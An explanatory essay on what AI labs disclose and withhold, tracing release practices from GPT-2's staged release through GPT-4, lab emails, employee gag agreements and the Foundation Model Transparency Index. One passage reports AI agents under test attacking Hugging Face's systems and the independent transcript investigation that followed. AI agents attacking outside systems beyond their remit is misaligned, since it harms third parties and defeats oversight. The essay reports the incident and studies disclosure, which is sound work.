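# Transparency and Secrecy in AI Labs: What Is Disclosed, What Is Withheld, and What Publishing the Full Record Would Take

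## What can an AI lab disclose, and to whom?

An AI lab is an organisation that trains large AI models. The best known are companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's DeepSeek, but a few are nonprofits or volunteer collectives. By the time a lab releases a model, it has the model itself, the data and code used to make it, and the results of its safety tests, none of which outsiders have. Once people use the model, the lab can also store what they type and how the model responds. Debates about transparency in AI labs are mostly about how much of this material outsiders should see, and which outsiders should see it.

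*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, divides the problem into what a lab should disclose and to whom. Timing should be added, because disclosing a dangerous flaw a year late is much less effective.

### What there is to disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers on 100 items, including the water used in the final training run, the lab's organisation chart and its protections for whistleblowers. Most of what a lab can disclose falls into eleven broader kinds of material, each illustrated here with an example from an imagined language model, Heron.

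- Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. Heron's weights are a file of several hundred gigabytes.
- Code includes the programs that train the model and the programs that run it afterwards. One of Heron's training programs strips duplicate web pages out of the data.
- Training data is the material the model learned from, such as a newspaper archive that Heron's lab licensed.
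- Methods are the recipe: the model's design, the stages of training, the settings. A paper on how the lab taught Heron algebra by rewarding correct answers would disclose a method.
- Outputs are whatever the model returns, say a cover letter. They also carry information about the model, since a rival who collects enough of them can train another model on them, a technique that engineers call distillation.
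- A chain of thought is the text a model writes as it reasons, before its answer. Heron might spend half a page trying two ways to plan a delivery route and dropping one. A lab can show users that text, a summary of it, or nothing.
- Test results include Heron's score on a test of whether it will help someone build a weapon. Labs usually report such scores in a system card, the document they publish with a model to set out its tests, risks and safeguards.
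- Incidents are things that went wrong. Heron deletes a customer's database, and the lab writes up how.
- Safety policies are the lab's rules for itself, for instance that it will not release Heron to the public above a certain level of hacking skill.
- Agent transcripts come from models working as agents, which means taking many steps on their own with tools such as a web browser. A transcript is the log of one run: the agent's instructions, reasoning, actions and results. Heron's 400-step search for a bug in the lab's own software leaves one behind.
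- Conversation logs are the stored text of what a user typed and what the model answered, such as somebody's questions to Heron about a divorce.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the parts of a system that a lab can release into three overlapping groups: access to the model, components that help outsiders analyse its risks (documentation, training data, evaluation results), and components that help them replicate it (training code, settings, a technical paper). Agent transcripts and conversation logs don't clearly fit any of these groups, because the groups describe what goes into building a model and the logs are produced when it runs.

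A lab decides separately whether to disclose each kind of material. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) describes how Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT. Because its output was often offensive, they withheld the last piece of code it needed to produce text, but users could find substitute code online.

Heron's lab could put the weights online for anyone and describe the training data only as "public and licensed text". Outsiders could then run, probe and retrain Heron, but a novelist could not check whether it was trained on her books, and a researcher could not check whether the training data included questions from a published test. Alternatively, the lab could publish the entire dataset, with the code that cleaned it, and keep the weights on its own servers. The novelist could then search for her books, but outsiders could run Heron only on the lab's terms. It is hard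 to say which choice is more open, and the question may have no answer. Bommasani and colleagues make a related point when they distinguish openness, by which they mostly mean downloadable weights, from transparency. Labs that release weights scored better on average in the 2024 edition of the index, but releasing weights does not oblige a lab to explain how it made them.

### Open-weight and fully open models

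Governments have tried to clarify what "open" means because the word has caused confusion. In May 2026, the G7's digital and technology ministers set out four tiers of openness (G7, 2026). In all four, the lab releases the weights and the deployment code, which runs the model, free of charge.

| Tier | Licence | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights Available AI | Restricts use, for example by purpose or country | Not required | Not required |
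| Open Weights AI | Open source | Not required | Not required |
| Open Source AI | Open source | Required | Required, or a detailed description where sharing is legally or technically impossible |
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Open source | Required | Required in full |

An open-weight model is usually any model whose weights anyone may download, whatever the licence and whether or not the lab publishes its data and code. A fully open model includes the weights, data and code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, makes much the same distinction, because weights alone leave out the training code and most of the information about the data, so outsiders can use the model without being able to study how it was made.

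Open-weight models made up more than half of all commercially available foundation models in 2025, according to *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, on the OECD's AI policy site. Fully open models are rare among those that businesses pay attention to. When the analyst firm RedMonk (2026) applied the G7 tiers to a sample of 68 models, 28 were closed, 20 were Weights Available, and 20 were Open Weights. None reached either of the open-source tiers, though RedMonk noted some borderline cases.

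The version of Heron with public data and private weights fits no tier, because every tier requires public weights. Under RedMonk's method, it would presumably count as closed, like a model whose maker had published nothing.

People also may not be able to use a model that is available to them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on one's own hardware takes at least eight specialised chips, even when the model is compressed. The chips cost about $25,000 each, so eight cost about $200,000, not including servers. Anyone may download the model, but most people and many university departments cannot afford the hardware to run it.

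### Between open and closed

Most releases fall somewhere between a secret and a free download. Solaiman's 2023 paper arranges them along a gradient with six levels:

1. Fully closed. Only the lab, or one part of it, can use the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Google announced its image generator Imagen but kept it at this level.
2. Gradual or staged release. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes, from small to large, over nine months.
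3. Hosted access. People use the model through a website or an app and can do little more than type and read, as with the image generator Midjourney.
4. Access through an API, an interface that lets other people's programs send requests to the model. Researchers and businesses can do more with it, and the lab can track and limit what they do. GPT-3 came out this way in 2020.
5. Downloadable. The lab hands over the weights and withholds other parts, such as the training data.
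6. Fully open. Everything is public, as with BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than 1,000 researchers built in the open.

Staged release is an awkward fit among these levels because it describes a schedule, while the others describe what outsiders can access. GPT-2, for example, was released in stages but has long been downloadable. A lab can also limit hosted, API or downloadable access to people it has approved, which is called gating. Gating is weak for downloads because an approved person can pass the file on. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned to offer hosted access first and the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

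Shevlane observes that a model is both information, a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool that does work when it runs. A lab can therefore let people use the model without giving them the file. Shevlane calls this structured access, and it needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model, for what, and how much. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by retraining the model or building a copy. In GPT-3's early days, for example, OpenAI approved users one by one, banned some uses such as spam, judged others case by case, and could cut off anyone who broke the rules.

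In selective disclosure, by contrast, a lab publishes some pieces of information and holds back others. Shevlane puts GPT-2 in this category. OpenAI held back the larger versions for a time, but it could not control what people did with the versions it had already released. A lab cannot take back published information or stop recipients from sharing it. Know-how poses a further difficulty because a user who knows enough to do useful things with a model generally knows enough to do harmful things with it.

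The two schemes measure different things. If Heron's lab offered an API to everyone and never monitored the traffic, Heron would be at the fourth level of the gradient but have hardly any structured access. Labs now often vary the access terms within a single model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI would release its model Astra broadly but initially limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

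Structured access can also serve people who want to study a model. Shevlane suggests that an outside researcher could send the lab a program that analyses the model's inner workings. The lab would run it and send back the results without sharing the weights.

### Recipients and timing

A lab can disclose information to the public, selected researchers, auditors, governments or its rivals, and it can give each a different version. An incident in July 2026 shows how much these versions can differ. AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI published a 37-page account on August 26, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The same day, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis.

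METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three third-party investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in all, with about 1,300 agent transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of that reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. Removing or rewording parts of a record before others see it is called redaction. OpenAI had the whole record, the investigators had a large part of it, and everyone else had at most thirty quotations and had to rely on the investigators' account for the rest.

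Labs sometimes tell a government about a finding before they tell the public. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described two other attacks in detail, neither of which affected any system in use.

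Labs also disclose information to rivals, though less often. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results. They tested only models that were already available to the public.

A disclosure that suits one recipient may be useless to another. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build with it and 56 policymakers. Fifty-three percent of the builders said that current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 28% of the users and 49% of the policymakers. The policymaker figure is less reliable because the group was small and the researchers found many of its members through their own contacts.

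A lab can disclose information before a release, on the day of release, or long afterward. An evaluator may test a model weeks before the public sees it, a system card normally appears on release day, and an incident report can only follow an incident. A lab can also delay publication, so that outsiders learn about last year's work but not its current work.

### Full records

Nearly everything labs publish today is a selection. A lab might report in a system card that Heron refused 98% of dangerous requests. The full record would include every request, every reply and the rule for deciding what counted as a refusal. Full-record disclosure means giving outsiders access to complete records rather than extracts, summaries or scores chosen by the lab. That access need not extend to the whole public. Even complete transcripts may cover only part of an experiment. METR's investigators could read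 whole transcripts, but only of about 1,300 runs from an experiment that had launched tens of thousands of agents.

A lab could disclose three kinds of record: its research record, agent transcripts and conversation logs. The research record is the code, experiments, training curves (charts of how a model improves as it trains), designs and internal documents that a lab produces in building a model. It affects the lab's interests most directly, because it contains what a competitor would copy. Agent transcripts matter to the public because they show what AI systems do when nobody is directing each step. Conversation logs matter to users, who may have told a model things they have told nobody else. One kind of record can affect more than one of these groups. OpenAI's cuts to the METR report, for example, protected trade secrets that had appeared in agent transcripts.

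Even the very radical *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to a scenario about the coming decades, treats different kinds of information differently. It recommends "total research transparency", which *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises as a rule that everyone can see whatever any AI researcher can see. Under the plan, code and experiments would become public almost immediately. The chains of thought of agents doing AI research would go into a database inside the data centre, and anyone could request material from it. Nobody, including the lab's own staff, would have access to the weights. Most everyday use of models behind the frontier could run under zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs, so there would be no log of those conversations to disclose.

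## How did leading labs move from open publication to withholding?

When OpenAI started in 2015, AI researchers generally expected one another to publish their results and post the software online. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews with people in the field to explain why. Other researchers can use code to repeat an experiment, much as they would use a biologist's lab notebook, and the most exact description of a trained model is the model itself. Researchers who published a paper could ask for a citation but had no say over how others used their ideas. OpenAI promised to follow this custom, and its later decisions probably did more than any other lab's to weaken it.

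### OpenAI's promises and private doubts

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In its first post, OpenAI (2015) wrote that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world. It argued that a lab with no duty to make money could put the public first. The post encouraged researchers to publish but did not require it, which was a weaker commitment than many people later remembered.

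OpenAI's founders had discussed exceptions to open publication before the launch. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails made public by Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and by OpenAI itself. In June 2015 Sam Altman, now the chief executive, proposed to Musk "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". In November he wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The public announcement mentioned neither idea.

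Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Musk received an email arguing that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. The copy at Internal Tech Emails carries the signature of Demis Hassabis, who ran the rival lab DeepMind. Musk forwarded it to colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI, because someone unscrupulous with enough hardware could use its published work to build an unsafe system. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

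OpenAI's leaders expected from the start to withhold research for safety reasons, and they had a self-interested reason to be open in the meantime. This exchange therefore doesn't fit the familiar story of idealists slowly giving way to commerce. When Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's email to show that Musk had agreed to less openness, but the main text of its post ends the quotation just before the words about recruitment.

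A competitive argument for secrecy appears in the emails by January 2018. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Musk's car company, Tesla, told Musk that OpenAI could not match Google's spending. He said that continuing to publish might help Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and apply it at a larger scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and to Greg Brockman, another founder. Brockman had just told Musk that OpenAI did not encourage paper writing. He was explaining a low count of conference papers, and OpenAI also published code and blog posts, but the remark is hard to reconcile with the 2015 promise.

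The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, said that OpenAI published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing" and make it more important to share safety, policy and standards research. The Charter does not give competition as a reason for publishing less. OpenAI's leaders had read Karpathy's argument two months earlier, but nothing in the emails shows that it influenced the text.

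Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI reached trial in 2026. His lawyer argued that OpenAI abandoned its commitment to open sourcing after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023 (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

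### GPT-2 in four stages

The Charter's forecast came true within a year. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a prompt for a page or more, but getting a good sample usually took a few tries, and the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

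OpenAI published a technical paper, a version of the model less than a tenth of the full size, and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the larger versions, the training code and the dataset. Its stated reason was that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped the delay would give the field time to discuss what to do.

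The rest followed over nine months.

| 2019 | Largest version released | What else OpenAI shared |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and the code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | A dataset of outputs from all four sizes and a sample of the training text; access to the two largest versions for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | A report on publication norms and a template contract for sharing models |
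| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report |

OpenAI first reported that the three smaller GPT-2 models had 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later corrected these figures. The May dataset held about 250,000 samples for each model and setting, so that researchers could study bias and detection even for models they did not have. When deciding on the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would build something similar, and what people were already doing with the smallest version.

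By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It also had worrying results from researchers at Cornell University, who found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Automatic detectors reached accuracy in the low to mid-90s, but OpenAI thought a usable one would need 99.9% or more. If 100 of 10,000 posts come from a machine, a detector that is right 95% of the time catches 95 of them but also flags 495 of the 9,900 human posts, so people wrote about five in six of the posts it flags.

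In a post releasing a larger language model, OpenAI wrote that the research on persuasive text had made it more cautious about releasing such models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, gives the reasons for going ahead: minimal evidence of misuse, evidence of beneficial uses, and lessons from its partners. Synced (2019) reported the final release on November 5. OpenAI said then that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and that motivated people could build such models without its help. OpenAI never published the full training dataset.

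The lack of misuse is weak evidence either way, because the public had only the smaller versions for most of the nine months. Outsiders would have seen the same thing whether the full model was harmless or the delay had worked.

### The argument over withholding GPT-2

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers thought the decision to withhold the model was a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. The more careful critics mostly accepted that people could misuse the model but doubted that withholding it would help.

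Eric Zelikman argued for withholding the full GPT-2 model in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). His main worry was fake grassroots support. When somebody flooded the US communications regulator with comments against net neutrality, the fakes were detectable because they followed nearly identical templates. A model like GPT-2 could write any number of different short comments. They would not need to be very coherent, because fake news and online comments often aren't. The possible defences had drawbacks too. For instance, if websites verified every user's identity, people would lose their anonymity. Zelikman also thought the field should practise these decisions on a fairly harmless model before it faced a dangerous one.

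Hugh Zhang had argued the opposite in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He separated destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. Knowing about a virus does not protect people from it, but knowing about Photoshop makes them harder to fool with a fake picture, so he thought the best defence against GPT-2 was to let everyone use it. Zhang also thought the danger was overstated. Even OpenAI's most famous sample, a hand-picked news story about unicorns, gave them one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

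The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to how OpenAI had withheld the model. OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before the announcement but had not offered it to academics, and it had published a bullet-point list of risks where EFF wanted a rigorous assessment. EFF also rejected OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, that means reporting a flaw to the software company and publishing it after the company has fixed it. No company could fix the problem of believable fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing the rest. EFF's larger fear was that other private labs, which already had reasons to keep their data and code private, would decide that withholding was acceptable.

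The cost of copying GPT-2 mattered in the debate over withholding it. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that training the full model in a month would take 80 graphics chips and about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. A government running a disinformation campaign could easily pay that, but many people who might study the model or build defences against it could not. Howard, who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, saw value in a couple of months' warning but ended undecided.

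Zelikman also expected someone to copy the model within months and conceded that the worst actors could build their own. So the disagreement was about how much a delay of a few months would help. That depended on whether lawmakers, websites and researchers would use the time, and whether they could prepare without the model. OpenAI addressed part of EFF's complaint in the later stages of its release, because by August four research institutions were studying the full version.

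### Copies, imitators and hindsight

In June 2019 a student named Connor Leahy announced that he had replicated the full model and would release it on July 1. He had used free computing from Google, about 200 hours of work and several hundred euros. He published a long defence of his plan and invited people to change his mind. An hour's conversation with OpenAI's staff did not, but a later one with a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute persuaded him not to release the model. He concluded that someone would eventually build a model that really was dangerous, and that by then researchers would need a habit of respecting one another's safety concerns. His copy had also turned out weaker than the smallest version OpenAI had released. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University released a working 1.5-billion-parameter copy, which took about $50,000 worth of computing,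 close to Howard's estimate.

Other developers followed OpenAI's example. Crootof (2019) lists several in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*. Hugging Face, for example, limited its release of a chatbot, and the makers of Grover, a similar language model, at first held back the large version, partly because of OpenAI's arguments. Crootof, a law professor, also described what she called the pretext problem, in which a lab might exaggerate a danger to justify secrecy that serves its own interests. She proposed that labs explain what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can judge whether the reasons are credible.

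That only works if someone outside the lab can check. Auditors whom the lab chooses may fear losing access if they publish something unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access.

Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later co-founded Anthropic, reconsidered the caution around that release in a 2024 essay excerpted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). Clark thought that forecasts of AI risk tend to come true eventually, but that forecasters are bad at judging when, at what scale and how severely, which makes the forecasts a poor basis for present policy. He still supported one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor AI capabilities and their effects. Willison noted that by 2024, training a GPT-2-class model cost around $20.

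Miles Brundage, another member of the GPT-2 team, was less apologetic. In March 2025, after leaving OpenAI, he objected on X to a company document that presented GPT-2 as a case of outsized caution. He wrote that the full release would probably have been fine in hindsight, but that this did not make the caution disproportionate given what OpenAI knew at the time. He added that the company now recommended the same approach of releasing a model in steps and learning from each one. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credits it with leading OpenAI to that approach, which the company calls iterative deployment.

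Brundage seems right about GPT-2, where the delay was short and had fairly minor downsides. His defence applies much less to a model that a lab never releases. The safety reason also looks most sincere for GPT-2, because OpenAI eventually released the weights to everyone, including competitors.

### GPT-3 and the first mixed reasons

In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI created a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit, that capped investors' returns. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion, and its total investment had passed $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School. The draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk said OpenAI would focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products".

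In May 2020, OpenAI published a detailed paper on the design, training data and test results of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI did not release the model's weights. In June, it launched a commercial API through which approved customers could use the model.

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to the model instead of releasing the weights. Revenue would pay for OpenAI's research, including its safety work. The model was too large for most organisations to run themselves, so an API would let smaller businesses use it. OpenAI could also respond to misuse by changing or cutting off access. It listed the commercial reason first, whereas it had cited only harm when it withheld GPT-2.

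An API served both purposes, so OpenAI's choice of one does not show which purpose mattered more. Its licensing of GPT-3 is better evidence. On September 22, 2020, OpenAI announced that it had given Microsoft an exclusive licence to the model. Musk replied on Twitter that this seemed "like the opposite of open", according to The Mendocino Voice, which covered the 2026 trial. Safety could justify letting very few companies hold the model, but OpenAI chose Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI.

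OpenAI also set no schedule for releasing GPT-3's weights. It had released GPT-2 in stages, moving towards full publication as others made copies and no evidence of misuse appeared. It never released GPT-3's weights, even after BLOOM, a fully open model of almost exactly the same size, came out in 2022. BLOOM performed somewhat worse, so OpenAI could still argue that GPT-3 posed more risk. But that argument was now much weaker, and OpenAI still had a commercial reason to withhold the weights.

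### Meta's logbook and LLaMA's leaked weights

Meta moved toward openness for a while. In May 2022 its researchers released OPT-175B, a model built to roughly match GPT-3. They said outsiders could not properly study large language models while a few rich labs kept them private. Approved researchers could get the full model for non-commercial use, and anyone could download most of the smaller versions.

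Meta also published the team's logbook, more than 100 pages of notes that engineers wrote as they trained the model. It is one of the few substantial parts of a research record that a major company has ever released. The training was much messier than a normal paper would suggest. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. At times the model's error shot up, and the engineers had to return to an earlier saved copy and train more slowly from there. People planning a similar project could learn from these failures and see which decisions the team had improvised. However, the logbook did not include all of the experiments and internal discussions behind the project.

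In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters. The paper listed the sources of the training data and how much came from each. Meta again gave the weights only to researchers it approved, saying it wanted to prevent misuse. About a week later someone leaked the weights by posting a download link on the message board 4chan. Stable Diffusion's weights had also leaked the year before. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks before the release.

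Meta responded by opening up further. In July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most commercial uses. Yet the Llama 2 paper was vaguer about training data than the first LLaMA paper, describing it only as a new mix of publicly available sources. Meta may have had a legal motive, which would be enough to explain its silence without concerns about safety or competition. That same month, the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other writers sued the company over copyright, and their complaint relied on the list of sources in the first paper.

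### GPT-4 and the competitive landscape

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a technical report of about 100 pages, including the system card. The report covered test results and risks at length but omitted the model's size, the hardware and computing power used, the makeup of the training data and the details of the training method. It disclosed little more about how OpenAI built GPT-4 than that the model was of the same broad type as its predecessors and that OpenAI had trained it on public and licensed data and then refined it with human feedback.

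OpenAI said it withheld details about GPT-4 because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". It also promised to share more details with some third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of transparency. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic complained that outsiders could not tell where the model was likely to go wrong without knowing what was in its training data.

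Sutskever ranked the two reasons, competition and safety, in an interview with *The Verge* that week. He said that GPT-4 had taken a great deal of work and that many companies wanted to build the same thing. Safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in the past. The interview is the clearest evidence of motive from this period, because a lab's chief scientist had good reason to put safety first but put competition first instead. OpenAI gave mixed reasons again in September 2024, when it hid the raw chains of thought of its model o1 and listed competitive advantage among the considerations.

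Google began withholding more at about the same time. Its 2022 paper on the language model PaLM gave the model's size, 540 billion parameters, and described its design and data. A year later, Google left the size and the details of the design out of its report on PaLM 2. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff at a meeting in February, three months after ChatGPT came out, to share papers only after the company had turned the work into products. Safety doesn't easily explain this rule, since launching a product doesn't make a dangerous method safer to publish.

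### What departing employees could say

As labs published less, their employees became one of the few remaining sources of information about them. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had also restricted what departing employees could say. *We Must Put an End to AI's Culture of Secrecy* (Revanur, 2024) reports that they had to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise, and that anyone who refused to sign risked losing all their vested equity (company shares they had already earned).

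After the news site Vox reported the terms, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that it was removing the language. OpenAI later released former employees from the agreements. Its usual reasons for secrecy, protecting trade secrets and dangerous technical details, would not have justified the terms, because an ordinary confidentiality agreement already covers both. A lifetime ban on criticism also covers opinions based on public facts, so its main use is to protect the company's reputation.

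On June 4, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about AI. They wrote that labs had a great deal of non-public information about their systems' capabilities and risks, but only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. They argued that whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the employees were not yet regulated.

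The letter asked labs to stop enforcing bans on criticism, to let staff criticize them openly, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. The signatories also wanted protection for employees who made confidential information public after other routes had failed. They accepted that labs had trade secrets to protect, and that employees should try the anonymous route first once an adequate one existed.

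## How much do leading labs disclose now?

In October 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities began scoring AI companies on how much they tell the public. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few measures of disclosure repeated over several years. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, came out in December 2025 and covers 13 companies. It scores each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the index is a better guide to their general disclosure habits than to what they disclose about their current models.

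### How the index works

The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company. Thirty-four are about what went into the model, including data, computing power and money. Thirty are about the model itself and how the company released it, and 36 are about what happens once people use it. Each question has notes on what counts as an adequate answer. Heron's lab, for example, would get a point for publishing the size of its training data, but not for calling the dataset "very large".

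Two researchers score every answer separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 answers and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and could correct them or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

Each question is worth one point, and a company's total is the sum of its points. A company earns one point for disclosing how much water the final training run used, and one for testing a model's risks before release and publishing the results. Points don't depend on what the disclosure shows, so a lab that reports high carbon emissions earns the same point as one that reports low emissions.

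IBM scored 95, the highest total in the index's history. It was the only company that described its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the data. xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The best-known labs were in between, with Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaging 36. The researchers suspect that major companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little to gain from a high one.

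### The fall from 58 to 40

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Both the questions and the companies changed in 2025, so the 17-point drop is a poor measure of how much less companies disclosed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents the drop as a real decline, and some of it probably was.

The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 questions. For 2025 the researchers kept nine of them, adapted others into 36 more, and wrote 55 new ones. Several of the adapted questions are harder. A company could previously earn a point for any clear description of what its model can do, even one as broad as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

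Four companies were also new to the index, and all scored badly: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The nine returning companies averaged about 49, compared with about 41 for all 13, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the fall. The absence of five companies from the 2024 index also affects the comparison.

Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to write a report on their own practices, down from 74% in 2024. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The drop matters because companies often disclose new facts in these reports, on an average of about 17 questions each in 2024. Anthropic and Mistral wrote no reports in 2025, so the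 researchers gathered what they could from public sources, with help from an AI agent.

Specific disclosures that stopped are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, reported the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it still had one of the three highest scores. Fewer companies described the stages of their training. Rankings are also informative, because every company faces the same questions in a given year. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but were the bottom two in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025. IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, raised their scores despite the harder questions.

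### What companies keep most private

Companies disclosed the least about their training data, how people use their models, and the computing power that went into them.

| Subject | Average share of available points |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data, such as size and languages | 15% |
| How people use the model | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and its effects | 29% |
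| Where the training data came from | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Release process | 69% |
| Rules for users | 69% |

Eight of the 13 companies earned no points for disclosing the properties of their training data. Ten disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact. Only IBM and Writer reported how much computing power they used to train their models. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that labs could publish that figure right away because they already know it. She quotes Altman's recent statement that OpenAI wants to be "extremely transparent".

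Companies disclose more about what their models can do than about what could go wrong. Twelve of the 13 published capability test results, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. The researchers suggest this is because good capability scores attract customers, while evidence of risk could help someone sue. The capability scores are also hard to check, because only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers could not tell how much of a high score came from memorization.

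The researchers recognise that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to hide their data, and that competition gives them a reason to hide their computing power. But they conclude that secrecy is mainly a choice, since IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. That conclusion seems hasty, because IBM was not competing to build the most capable model. It estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million in total, and it probably gave away much less by publishing its recipe than OpenAI or Anthropic would have. IBM's score is good evidence that a company can disclose this much and stay in business, but weaker evidence that a frontier lab could do so without losing more than IBM did.

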